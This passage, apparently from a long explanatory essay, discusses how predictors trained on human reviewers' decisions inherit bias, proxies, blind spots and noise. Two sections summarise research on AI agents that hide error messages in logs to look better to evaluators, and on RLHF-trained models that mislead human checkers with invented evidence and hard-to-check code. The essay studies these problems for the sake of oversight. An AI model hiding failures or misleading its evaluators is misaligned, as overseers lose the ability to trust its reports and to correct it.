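Rambachan and Roth illustrated their results with 2008 to 2013 records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk program, under which police stopped and sometimes searched people on the street. The data include more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. The direction of the bias is different here because the selected cases are the people whom officers searched. Officers who are biased against African Americans search them on weaker suspicion. Those searches turn up contraband less often, so a model trained on the results predicts a lower risk for African Americans. If officers searched every African American they stopped, the search results for that group would involve no selection.

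The researchers kept only stops of African Americans and non-Hispanic whites that led to a search, because only those showed whether the person carried contraband. They trained a model on one part of these searches to estimate the chance of contraband from the person's age, gender, build and race, the time and place of the stop, and the officer's stated reason for it. They then applied the model to the other part and "undid" the searches that fell below a threshold set separately for each race. Half of the searches always remained, but the share of those that involved African Americans ranged from 80% to 95%.

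Finally, they hid the officers' stated reasons, to stand in for private information, and trained the three kinds of model on the remaining data. As the simulated bias grew, the model of outcomes among searched people placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the model of search decisions and the model with zeros filled in placed more of them there.

The simulation shows that the pattern appears with real features and limited data, which the theorems do not guarantee. It is much weaker evidence about actual police, because Rambachan and Roth added the bias artificially, in exactly the form their theory assumes, and any bias among the real officers had already influenced which searches took place.

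### When reversal fails

Reversal needs several conditions at once, and some of them are hard to check in practice.

A stricter bar can make approved contractors look better than contractors with the same description really are only if the reviewer has useful private information. If the decision depended only on the recorded description and the group, the reviewer would approve either all or none of the contractors who share both. If all of them got access, 88.5% would use it properly, which is the true rate for that description. If none did, the record would contain no outcomes for them.

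The reversal also requires the bias to work as a higher bar. Suppose instead that the reviewer can judge employees from a phone call but can't judge contractors, and so approves 70% of contractors at random. The approved contractors are then a fair sample of all contractors, and 88.5% of them use the data properly, compared with 92.8% of the approved employees. A model trained on these outcomes scores contractors lower, so the bias passes to the model even though the developer avoided using the decision as the label. Rambachan and Roth note that their conclusions may not hold when discrimination takes the form of stereotypes or unequal noise of this kind. They do prove that the reversal still occurs when the reviewer's estimates contain ordinary random error, provided the error is unrelated to the private information and has a suitably shaped distribution, such as the normal distribution.

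People must record the outcome itself without bias. Rambachan and Roth give the example of police who plant evidence on African Americans or ignore evidence against whites. At the software company, the same problem would arise if security staff checked contractors more closely than employees and so caught more of the contractors' misuse.

The results also assume that the developer does not try to correct for selection and has enough data to learn the averages exactly. The model must also be able to tell the groups apart, which it can often do without a group label.

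### Deleting the group label

Removing the column that records who is a contractor prevents inherited bias only if nothing else in the record indicates contractor status. A feature that does indicate it is a proxy for the group.

Suppose 95% of contractors and 5% of employees write from an outside email address. A model without the contractor label can still use the address. The reviewer approved 71% of requests from outside addresses and 89% of those from company addresses, and the model learns these two rates. Because most contractors use outside addresses and most employees use company ones, the average score is 71.9% for contractors and 88.1% for employees, a gap of 16.2 points compared with the original 20. The few employees with outside addresses now score 71%, although the reviewer was not biased against employees.

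Real records rarely have one feature this revealing, but several weaker ones can together reveal the group. A model can use these features without representing the group, because it only has to learn that they predict rejection. They do so because the reviewer rejected the people who have them. Deleting the label would have no effect if the features identified the group perfectly. If they carried no information about the group, everyone would score 80%, and the reviewer's strictness with contractors would lower employees' scores too.

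In intermediate cases, deleting the label can have stranger effects. In Rambachan and Roth's example, officers become more biased and search additional African Americans who have a feature that is much more common among whites. A model without access to race then changes its predictions for whites more than for African Americans. Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race may sometimes reduce discrimination. The developer of an approval predictor also needs to keep the label somewhere to calculate the 16.2-point gap.

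### St George's and Amazon

A clear case of a program inheriting bias from past decisions comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the late 1970s, a member of staff wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants, and adjusted it until it agreed with the selection panel's gradings 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program screened every application. Two doctors at the school later took their concerns to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission investigated and published its report in 1988.

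The program gave lower scores to women and to applicants with non-European names, whatever their academic record. The application form did not ask about race, so the program used names and places of birth as proxies. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or ethnic origin. In an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* that year, Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that the program had reproduced the panel's bias without adding any.

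St George's is very good evidence because its staff could read the program and see the points it took off. When people did the screening, the same penalties had been hidden among many separate judgements. The school also had an explicit target, agreement with the panel, and the program met it very well.

Amazon's recruiting tool is more famous, but there is less public evidence about it. In October 2018 Reuters reported, citing five unnamed people familiar with the project, that an Amazon team had been building models since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to those terms but could not rule out other proxies for gender, and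 Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The story illustrates proxies well, since nobody had to give the models an applicant's sex. It is weaker evidence that recruiters' bias passed to a model, because Reuters did not report exactly what the models learned to predict. A tool that looks for résumés like those of past applicants would penalise rare words even if every past hiring decision had been fair.

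### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco could eventually produce better evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its personnel software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. More than 11,500 organisations use the software. No court has yet decided whether it discriminated against him or anyone else.

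According to lawyers at Duane Morris in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants allege that Workday's tools rely on historical hiring data and apply the same screening logic for many employers. The applicants' experts calculated that the gap in rejections between Black applicants and others was more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and that the gap for women was more than 15. These figures measure how unlikely the gaps are to be accidental, not how large they are. With half a million applicants in each of two groups and rejection rates near 90%, a difference of about 1.1 percentage points would produce a figure of 18 standard deviations.

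The applicants also say that the software uses "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment, which may result from illness or disability, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Workday denies the claims. It says that its customers make the hiring decisions, that it tests its products for bias, and that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits such as race or age. Even if the last point is true, the software could still be biased, because work history is a qualification that can also be a proxy for a protected trait.

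Judge Rita Lin has so far ruled on which claims may continue. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. On 22 June 2026 she refused most of Workday's request to dismiss the amended lawsuit. A judge at that stage assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would be illegal, so the ruling is not evidence that the allegations are true.

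The current dispute is about who can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a group claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to certify a class action that could cover millions. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to dissolve the age-discrimination group. As of mid-November she had not ruled on either request, and a hearing on the class action is due in March 2027.

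The Workday case involves three features. One compares the skills on a résumé with those in a job advertisement, one grades how well an application fits the job, and one searches for past applicants who might suit a new opening. Workday argues that two companies built them and trained them on different data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post that quotes the company's brief. If that is correct, the three features could have different biases. A feature trained on recruiters' past choices would inherit the recruiters' bias, a feature trained on the performance of people they hired might reverse it, and a feature that only matches lists of skills might have learned nothing from past decisions. The court has not determined which of these descriptions fits, and even proof of a large disparity would not show its source.

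### Reward models and African American Language

Research on reward models has the same gap in its evidence, since researchers can inspect the models but not the reviewers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports tests of 17 reward models on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The researchers compared it with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety that schools and employers usually treat as standard.

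The researchers started from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. After removing the programming questions, they translated the texts into African American Language with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had checked the rules in earlier research. The translation was meant to preserve the meaning, so the better answer should have stayed better.

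All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. Given the original wording, one model picked the answer that refused, but when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it picked the answer that gave a number.

The models also gave the translated answers lower scores, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, a moderate to large difference. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored answers in mainstream English above answers in the same dialect as the prompt. A language model trained on such scores would learn to reply in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

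Texts written by people gave a less uniform result. The researchers paired social media posts and transcribed speech in African American Language with mainstream versions that people had written. Six models significantly preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred the originals, and two showed no significant difference. When the researchers instead measured how closely each text resembled the dialect on a continuous scale, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that resembled it more. These texts had no prompts and looked little like a chatbot's answers, so scoring them was outside the models' usual task. But translation rules can produce sentences that no speaker would write, and a reward model may penalise the awkwardness of the translated texts. The evidence of a bias against the dialect is strong for machine-translated answers but unsettled for natural ones.

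The study doesn't show that the bias came from reviewers. The researchers had no record of how individual annotators judged the two dialects, and little is publicly known about who annotated most such datasets. Biased annotators are a plausible source, since earlier studies found that people often label tweets in African American Language as offensive. The researchers give evidence for a different explanation, that the training data contain little text in the dialect. They could find training data for 13 of the models, and a program that estimates how closely a text matches the dialect gave those data average scores of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the texts that speakers had written. A reward model trained on little text in a dialect can judge it badly even if every annotator was fair. Some of the bias may also come from the language models on which developers build reward models.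 And some popular training sets, such as UltraFeedback, contain ratings by another language model instead of a human reviewer.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask the same annotators to judge matched answers in both dialects, then train one reward model on their choices and another on those choices corrected for any difference in how they judged the dialects. If both models still gave the dialect lower scores, the annotators could not be the main cause.

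It is also uncertain which kind of reply the reward model should prefer. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that prefers replies in standard English may therefore match what some of these users want. The drop in accuracy is easier to call an error, because people who ask questions in African American Language don't want worse answers.

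## What the reviewer could not see or did not notice

A reviewer's blind spots are harder to find than a higher bar for contractors. The reviewer knows who the contractors are, but approves a faulty item without knowing that anything is wrong. The reviewer may lack the information that would reveal the fault, or may regularly miss a fault that is in plain view. Some kinds of item never reach the reviewer, so a predictor trained on the reviewer's past decisions can only guess about them.

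### Three kinds of blind spot

Suppose employees at the software company ask to run scripts on a server that holds customer data, and the request form shows each script's name but not its code. Of 1,000 scripts, 20 secretly copy customer records to an outside address. The reviewer approves 95% of the requests, for reasons that have nothing to do with copying, so 19 of the 20 harmful scripts get through. The predictor learns that harmful and harmless scripts both have a 95% chance of approval. Letting it read the code would not help, because the reviewer approved the scripts that copy records just as often as the others. In general, if h is a hidden feature and x includes everything that influenced the reviewer, then

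Pr(D = 1 | x, h) = Pr(D = 1 | x),

and the best prediction of the decision ignores h.

If a reviewer sometimes overlooks a fault, the record still contains some rejections for it. Suppose 100 requests ask for permission to change customer records when the job only requires reading them. The form shows this in the middle of a long list of settings, and the reviewer notices it 20 times and approves the other 80 requests. A predictor that receives the list learns that such requests have an 80% chance of approval. If the company lets it approve everything with a score above 50%, it approves all 100, including the 20 that the reviewer caught.

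Suppose nobody has ever asked this reviewer for payroll data, because managers used to settle those requests by email. The company then lacks the decisions as well as the outcomes, but the predictor still returns a score. In a logistic regression like Hedwig's, the feature "asks for payroll data" is 0 in every row, so training leaves its weight where it started. If the weight started at 0, a payroll request gets the same score as a similar request for ordinary data, say 90%. If an engineer started it at −4, the payroll request gets 14%. Both models fit the record equally well, and testing them on held-back decisions can't show which is more accurate on payroll requests, because those decisions include none. A language model would guess from its general training, and the guess may be sensible, but it isn't evidence about this reviewer.

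### Evaluators who see only the log

Hidden information can do more damage when developers use the predictor to train another system, because that system may learn to hide things. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem for reward models in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

In their model, an AI agent carries out a task and a human evaluator compares records of what it did. Let s be everything that happened and o(s) the part that the evaluator sees, such as a log file. The evaluator has a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability that they give to each possible course of events s′ after seeing o. Let G(s) be the true value of what happened, by the evaluator's own preferences. The evaluator can't see s, so they judge a log by its expected value:

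G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′).

If the same events always produce the same log, a reward model trained in the usual way learns G_obs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. An agent trained on the model's scores therefore maximises how good its work looks to the evaluator.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error, the agent loses 5 points. The agent can also suppress error messages by adding a few characters to the command. It then loses 6 points for a failure, because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors, but the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

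Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks an early stop and a hidden failure are equally likely. An early stop is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the evaluator values the ambiguous log at −2. The agent's three options then compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
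|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but its apparent value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training selects it, although the evaluator would have marked it down if they had seen it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent's behaviour looks better to the evaluator than the best behaviour does, and that the evaluator overestimates it by more.

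The evaluator would have to be very suspicious to remove the incentive to hide failures in this case. Hiding a failure looks better than logging it whenever the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding. Here r is 1, so the threshold is 83%.

An evaluator's suspicion can also lead training to select worse behaviour. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so that the best choice is to stop after the drivers, but the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. The evaluator then values stopping at −4.4 on average and hiding errors at −2.86. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training therefore selects the fully logged attempt, which will probably fail, because the error message shows that the agent hid nothing. Lang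 and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent makes the evaluator underestimate its work less, but does worse work to achieve that. They prove that when the log depends only on what happened, and training selects a suboptimal behaviour over an optimal one, the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator sees and believes could try to infer G from the evaluator's choices. This sometimes works, but it can fail in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Even with unlimited comparisons, the developer can learn only an average value for the two kinds of successful installation. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small simulations in which standard training chose the wrong behaviour. It led to the right behaviour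 in three, but they attribute one of those results to luck. They also note that nobody knows a real person's beliefs this exactly.

The proofs show that the incentive exists, and the simulations use an artificial evaluator, so neither shows how often deployed systems behave this way. But even a predictor that is never used to train another system has part of the problem, because it would score the hidden failure at −2, as the evaluator did, when the true value is −5.

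### Wrong answers that persuade people

The evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model draws reasonable conclusions from an incomplete log. Real evaluators also miss faults they could have found. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model for human approval makes such faults harder to notice. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually uses a reward model.

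Their experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and 10 students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing which answers came from the model before RLHF and which came from the model after it. The researchers could check the judgements because other readers had settled the right answers to the reading questions without a time limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

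The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model built from general comparisons of chatbots. For programs, they had too few human judgements to build a reward model. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

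| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

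The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators who had to choose between two answers ended up choosing correctly less than half the time.

Evaluators who checked programs tried no less hard on the trained model's work, spending slightly longer on it than on the earlier model's, 558 seconds compared with 540. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one case the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easy to find. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently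 for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

These are early results from small models, and there is now good reason to doubt them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the paper's code and experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit, and may explain a significant part of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

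Their criticism mainly concerns how the models came to write misleading answers. It gives less reason to doubt that people approved those answers, which matters to anyone who trains models on such approvals. The programming result had another weakness from the start, because its reward was a stand-in for human approval. Wen and colleagues defend the stand-in by noting that it matched evaluators' judgements nearly as well as evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Still, the sizes of the increases in the table are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary RLHF, particularly on today's much stronger models.

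### People miss what they rarely see

Reviewers can miss faults because faults are rare, even when no system has learned to disguise them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

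The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Suppose each item gives the observer some level of suspicion, and they report a target when that level exceeds a threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of 0 for harmless items and another with an average of 2 for targets, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages is the observer's sensitivity, or how well they can tell targets from harmless items. With a threshold of 1, they miss 16% of targets and raise a false alarm on 16% of harmless items. With a threshold of 1.5, they miss 31% of targets and raise a false alarm on 7% of harmless items, although their sensitivity is the same.

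*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large difference, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to have the most extreme results, a common sign that studies with weak results go unpublished.

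A high threshold can be sensible. If targets appear in 1% of items, the observer in the example makes the fewest errors at a threshold of about 3.3. They then miss about 90% of targets but judge more than 99% of all items correctly, compared with 84% at a threshold of 1. That threshold is too high if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as when the target is a tumour or a script that leaks customer records.

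The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays that showed cancer and 50 that did not into the normal work of a hospital's 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the X-rays the radiologists read in that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 X-rays in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew the second session was a study, but one would expect them to take more care with real patients. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained airport staff miss rare targets too.

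People do not always miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports a search task with medical images in which they did not, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

A reviewer who approves nearly every request is in much the same position as the radiologists. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests have a serious fault, and the reviewer misses 30% of them, as people did in the 2005 experiment. The record then contains 30 mistaken approvals and, if the reviewer rejects nothing else, 70 rejections. A predictor that approved every request would agree with 99.3% of these decisions without recognising any faults.

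The overall rejection rate can also make a reviewer look more alert than they are. In a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Someone who rejects one request in ten for expired agreements gets plenty of practice at spotting that fault but almost none at spotting a script that copies records. If the reviewer catches only 27% of rare faults, they approve the other 73%, and a predictor that approves any request with a predicted chance of approval above 50% approves them all.

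What the predictor learns depends on why the reviewer misses faults. If the reviewer needs stronger evidence to flag a fault because faults are rare, the misses fall mostly on the less obvious ones, and the predictor learns to approve those. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people. If the reviewer's attention drifts at moments unrelated to the request, the misses are closer to random error, which a predictor can partly average out.

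According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, older vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An access request also waits for an answer, so the reviewer could look longer but may not. Like participants in laboratory search experiments, reviewers can get used to giving the same answer repeatedly.

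But people in a search experiment usually know what they are looking for. A reviewer has to read a request, work out what it would allow, and judge whether the job justifies it, often without a list of possible faults. Caruso and colleagues studied only visual search, so their estimate may not apply to this kind of judgement.

In many experiments, people learn after every item whether they were right, but a reviewer of access requests seldom learns whether an approval was a mistake. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more in experiments with this feedback than in those without it. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The laboratory figures may therefore overstate the effect on reviewers.

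Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories and, as one category became rarer, counted more borderline items as belonging to it. As real faults became rarer, a reviewer who behaved like this would start to reject harmless requests, and the predictor would learn to be too strict. This reversal has not appeared reliably in search experiments without feedback, but judging a request may be more like sorting than searching. The testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study missed most of the planted dangerous commands even early in a session, but we can't tell from that result alone how much rarity contributed.

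## Why a model of a reviewer can judge better than the reviewer

A model trained only on a reviewer's decisions can be more accurate than the reviewer, because people don't always judge the same case the same way. The reviewer at the software company may refuse a request on a bad morning and approve an identical one after lunch, whereas a model gives both the same score. If the reviewer's usual way of deciding is sound, a model that learns it and applies it every time will make fewer mistakes. This is the best argument for training on past decisions, and psychologists have been testing it for more than half a century.

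### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis (an old term for milder conditions such as anxiety) and had filled in the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only those scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

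For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. A linear regression multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Goldberg did not use the diagnoses to fit the models. He then measured how strongly the ratings and the models' predictions each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

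The psychologists' average correlation was 0.28 and the models' was 0.31. The gain is small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The gain also held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, the models were more accurate in 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, they were still more accurate in 72%.

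An equation that psychologists had worked out in the 1960s shows where the gain comes from. It uses four quantities:

- L is the correlation between the outcome and the best possible weighted sum of the recorded features.
- M is the correlation between that best sum and the weighted sum that imitates the reviewer.
- K is the correlation between the reviewer's ratings and the sum that imitates them.
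- U is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained in the outcome and in the ratings.

The two accuracies are then

reviewer's accuracy = M × L × K + U × √(1 − L²) × √(1 − K²)

model's accuracy = M × L.

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, M was 0.68, L was 0.46, K was 0.77 and U was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by K lowers the psychologist's figure by 0.07. The second term adds back about 0.05, because some of what the weighted sum misses is real insight, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. The psychologist's accuracy is therefore about 0.03 lower than the model's.

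Goldberg's measure does not detect one kind of consistent bias, a general readiness to see psychosis. The psychologists had to spread their ratings over the scale in fixed proportions, so this bias could not affect the results. Even without that requirement, correlation would not have detected it, because adding two steps to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged. A model can therefore score higher on this measure than the person it copies and still be exactly as harsh.

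### Does the expert's policy matter?

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents five such comparisons, including Dawes's own 1971 study of a University of Oregon admissions committee. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

| What people predicted | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
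| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students the committee admitted | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| The value of ellipses, under a rule the experimenters invented | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

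The models did better than the people in every row, even for the ellipses, where the true rule multiplied features together and no weighted sum could match it exactly.

The last two columns show the results for models with random weights and equal weights. Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 models with random weights for each task, fixing only the direction of each feature so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favour. On average these did about as well as the models of people, and equal weights did better still. If random weights work as well as an expert's, most of the benefit comes from adding up relevant facts the same way every time, and little from the expert's particular policy. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them.

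Modern approval predictors may lose part of the advantage that Goldberg's models had. Those models were weighted sums of 11 scores, which are too simple to reproduce most of a person's quirks, whereas a large neural network can learn many of them.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Their predictions were correct for 74% of the firms, and their models' predictions were correct for 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat their officers. Whether the officers or their models predicted better therefore depended on how the analyst prepared the features. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave correct predictions for 80% of the firms.

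Larger reviews have found the same pattern. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers (249 tasks in the version published in 2008). On average, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and their models' predictions had a correlation of 0.64. The models' figure is probably too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it as M × L and did not test the models on new cases, which they call the only real test. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews failed to correct properly for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the models' advantage shrank when people had more expertise or a chance to learn the task.

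### Bail judges in New York

Most of these studies asked people to make predictions for research, but *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied New York City judges' real decisions about whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law requires the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, so it is unusually clear what they should predict.

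The researchers trained a model to predict, from the recorded facts of a case, whether the judge would jail the defendant. The training data did not include who later failed to appear. A judge also sees things that the recorded facts leave out, such as the defendant's demeanour. If those things help, the judge's actual decisions should track risk better than the model's predictions of them. If they mostly distract, the predictions should track risk better. The predictions did, and the researchers concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

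The same model also reveals errors that it cannot remove. Among the defendants with the highest risk, its predicted chances of jail varied widely, and it predicted that judges would treat some of them as if they were low-risk. Because the model predicts from the recorded facts alone, this spread reflects a consistent tendency to misread certain cases. A model of the judges reproduces that tendency without exception. A different model, trained on whether defendants appeared, could have cut failures to appear by an estimated 24.7% with the same number of releases. That estimate depends partly on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved.

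### When 30% becomes zero and 60% becomes 100%

A predictor that outputs the reviewer's more likely decision for each kind of request removes errors that the reviewer makes less than half the time, but it always repeats errors that the reviewer makes more than half the time. Suppose that one kind of request always deserves approval. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 30% of these requests, the predictor approves all of them, and the error rate falls to 0%. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 60%, the predictor refuses all of them, and the error rate rises to 100%.

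Suppose every request deserves approval, but the reviewer refuses 10% of 900 ordinary requests and 60% of 100 requests from a distrusted department. The reviewer makes 90 + 60 = 150 mistakes. The predictor approves every ordinary request and refuses every request from the distrusted department, so it makes 100. It is more accurate overall, but the department's approval rate falls from 40% to zero.

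The rule assumes plenty of data. If the reviewer errs 30% of the time and the record holds only five decisions on a given kind of request, there is a 16% chance that the majority of them are wrong. With 25 decisions, the chance falls to about 2%. Many more decisions are needed when the error rate is close to one half. At an error rate of 45%, even 101 decisions leave a 16% chance of learning the wrong answer. When the error rate is that close to one half, a modest rise in the share of decisions made while tired can also flip the prediction for every request of that kind.

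The rule also requires the recorded features to identify the kind of request. Suppose 100 good requests, of which the reviewer approves 70, have the same description as 300 bad ones, of which the reviewer approves 30. The reviewer approves only 100 of the 400, so the predictor refuses them all, and the error rate on the good requests rises from 30% to 100%. A shared description can also help by accident, when it groups a kind of request that the reviewer usually gets wrong with a larger group that the reviewer usually gets right.

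Many deployed predictors use a threshold other than one half, and this changes which of the reviewer's errors they repeat. In the earlier example of the software company, the reviewer approves 90% of requests from employees and 70% from contractors, though the requests look identical on paper.

| Who decides, and how | Employees approved | Contractors approved |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 90% | 70% |
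| Predictor, approving scores above 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Predictor, approving scores above 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Predictor, approving at random in proportion to the score | 90% | 70% |

A threshold of 50% eliminates the gap between the groups, but it also eliminates every justified refusal. A threshold of 80%, which a cautious company might well choose, widens the 20-point gap to 100 points.

Reporting probabilities does not by itself remove a predictor's errors. The bias remains in the score and affects decisions once somebody uses it. Anyone who ranks these requests by score will put every contractor below every employee. Reward models have the same problem. If raters prefer the more formal of two equally good answers 60 times in 100, a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will get the formal one every time.

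Randomness in human decisions can help in another way when a model learns from outcomes. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of résumé screening, Cowgill (2020) argues that a model can remove human biases from its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it will codify the biases or make them worse. To learn what a recruiter was missing, the model needs results from people whom the bias would normally exclude, and it has those only if the recruiter was inconsistent enough to interview some of them.

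### Averaging over reviewers

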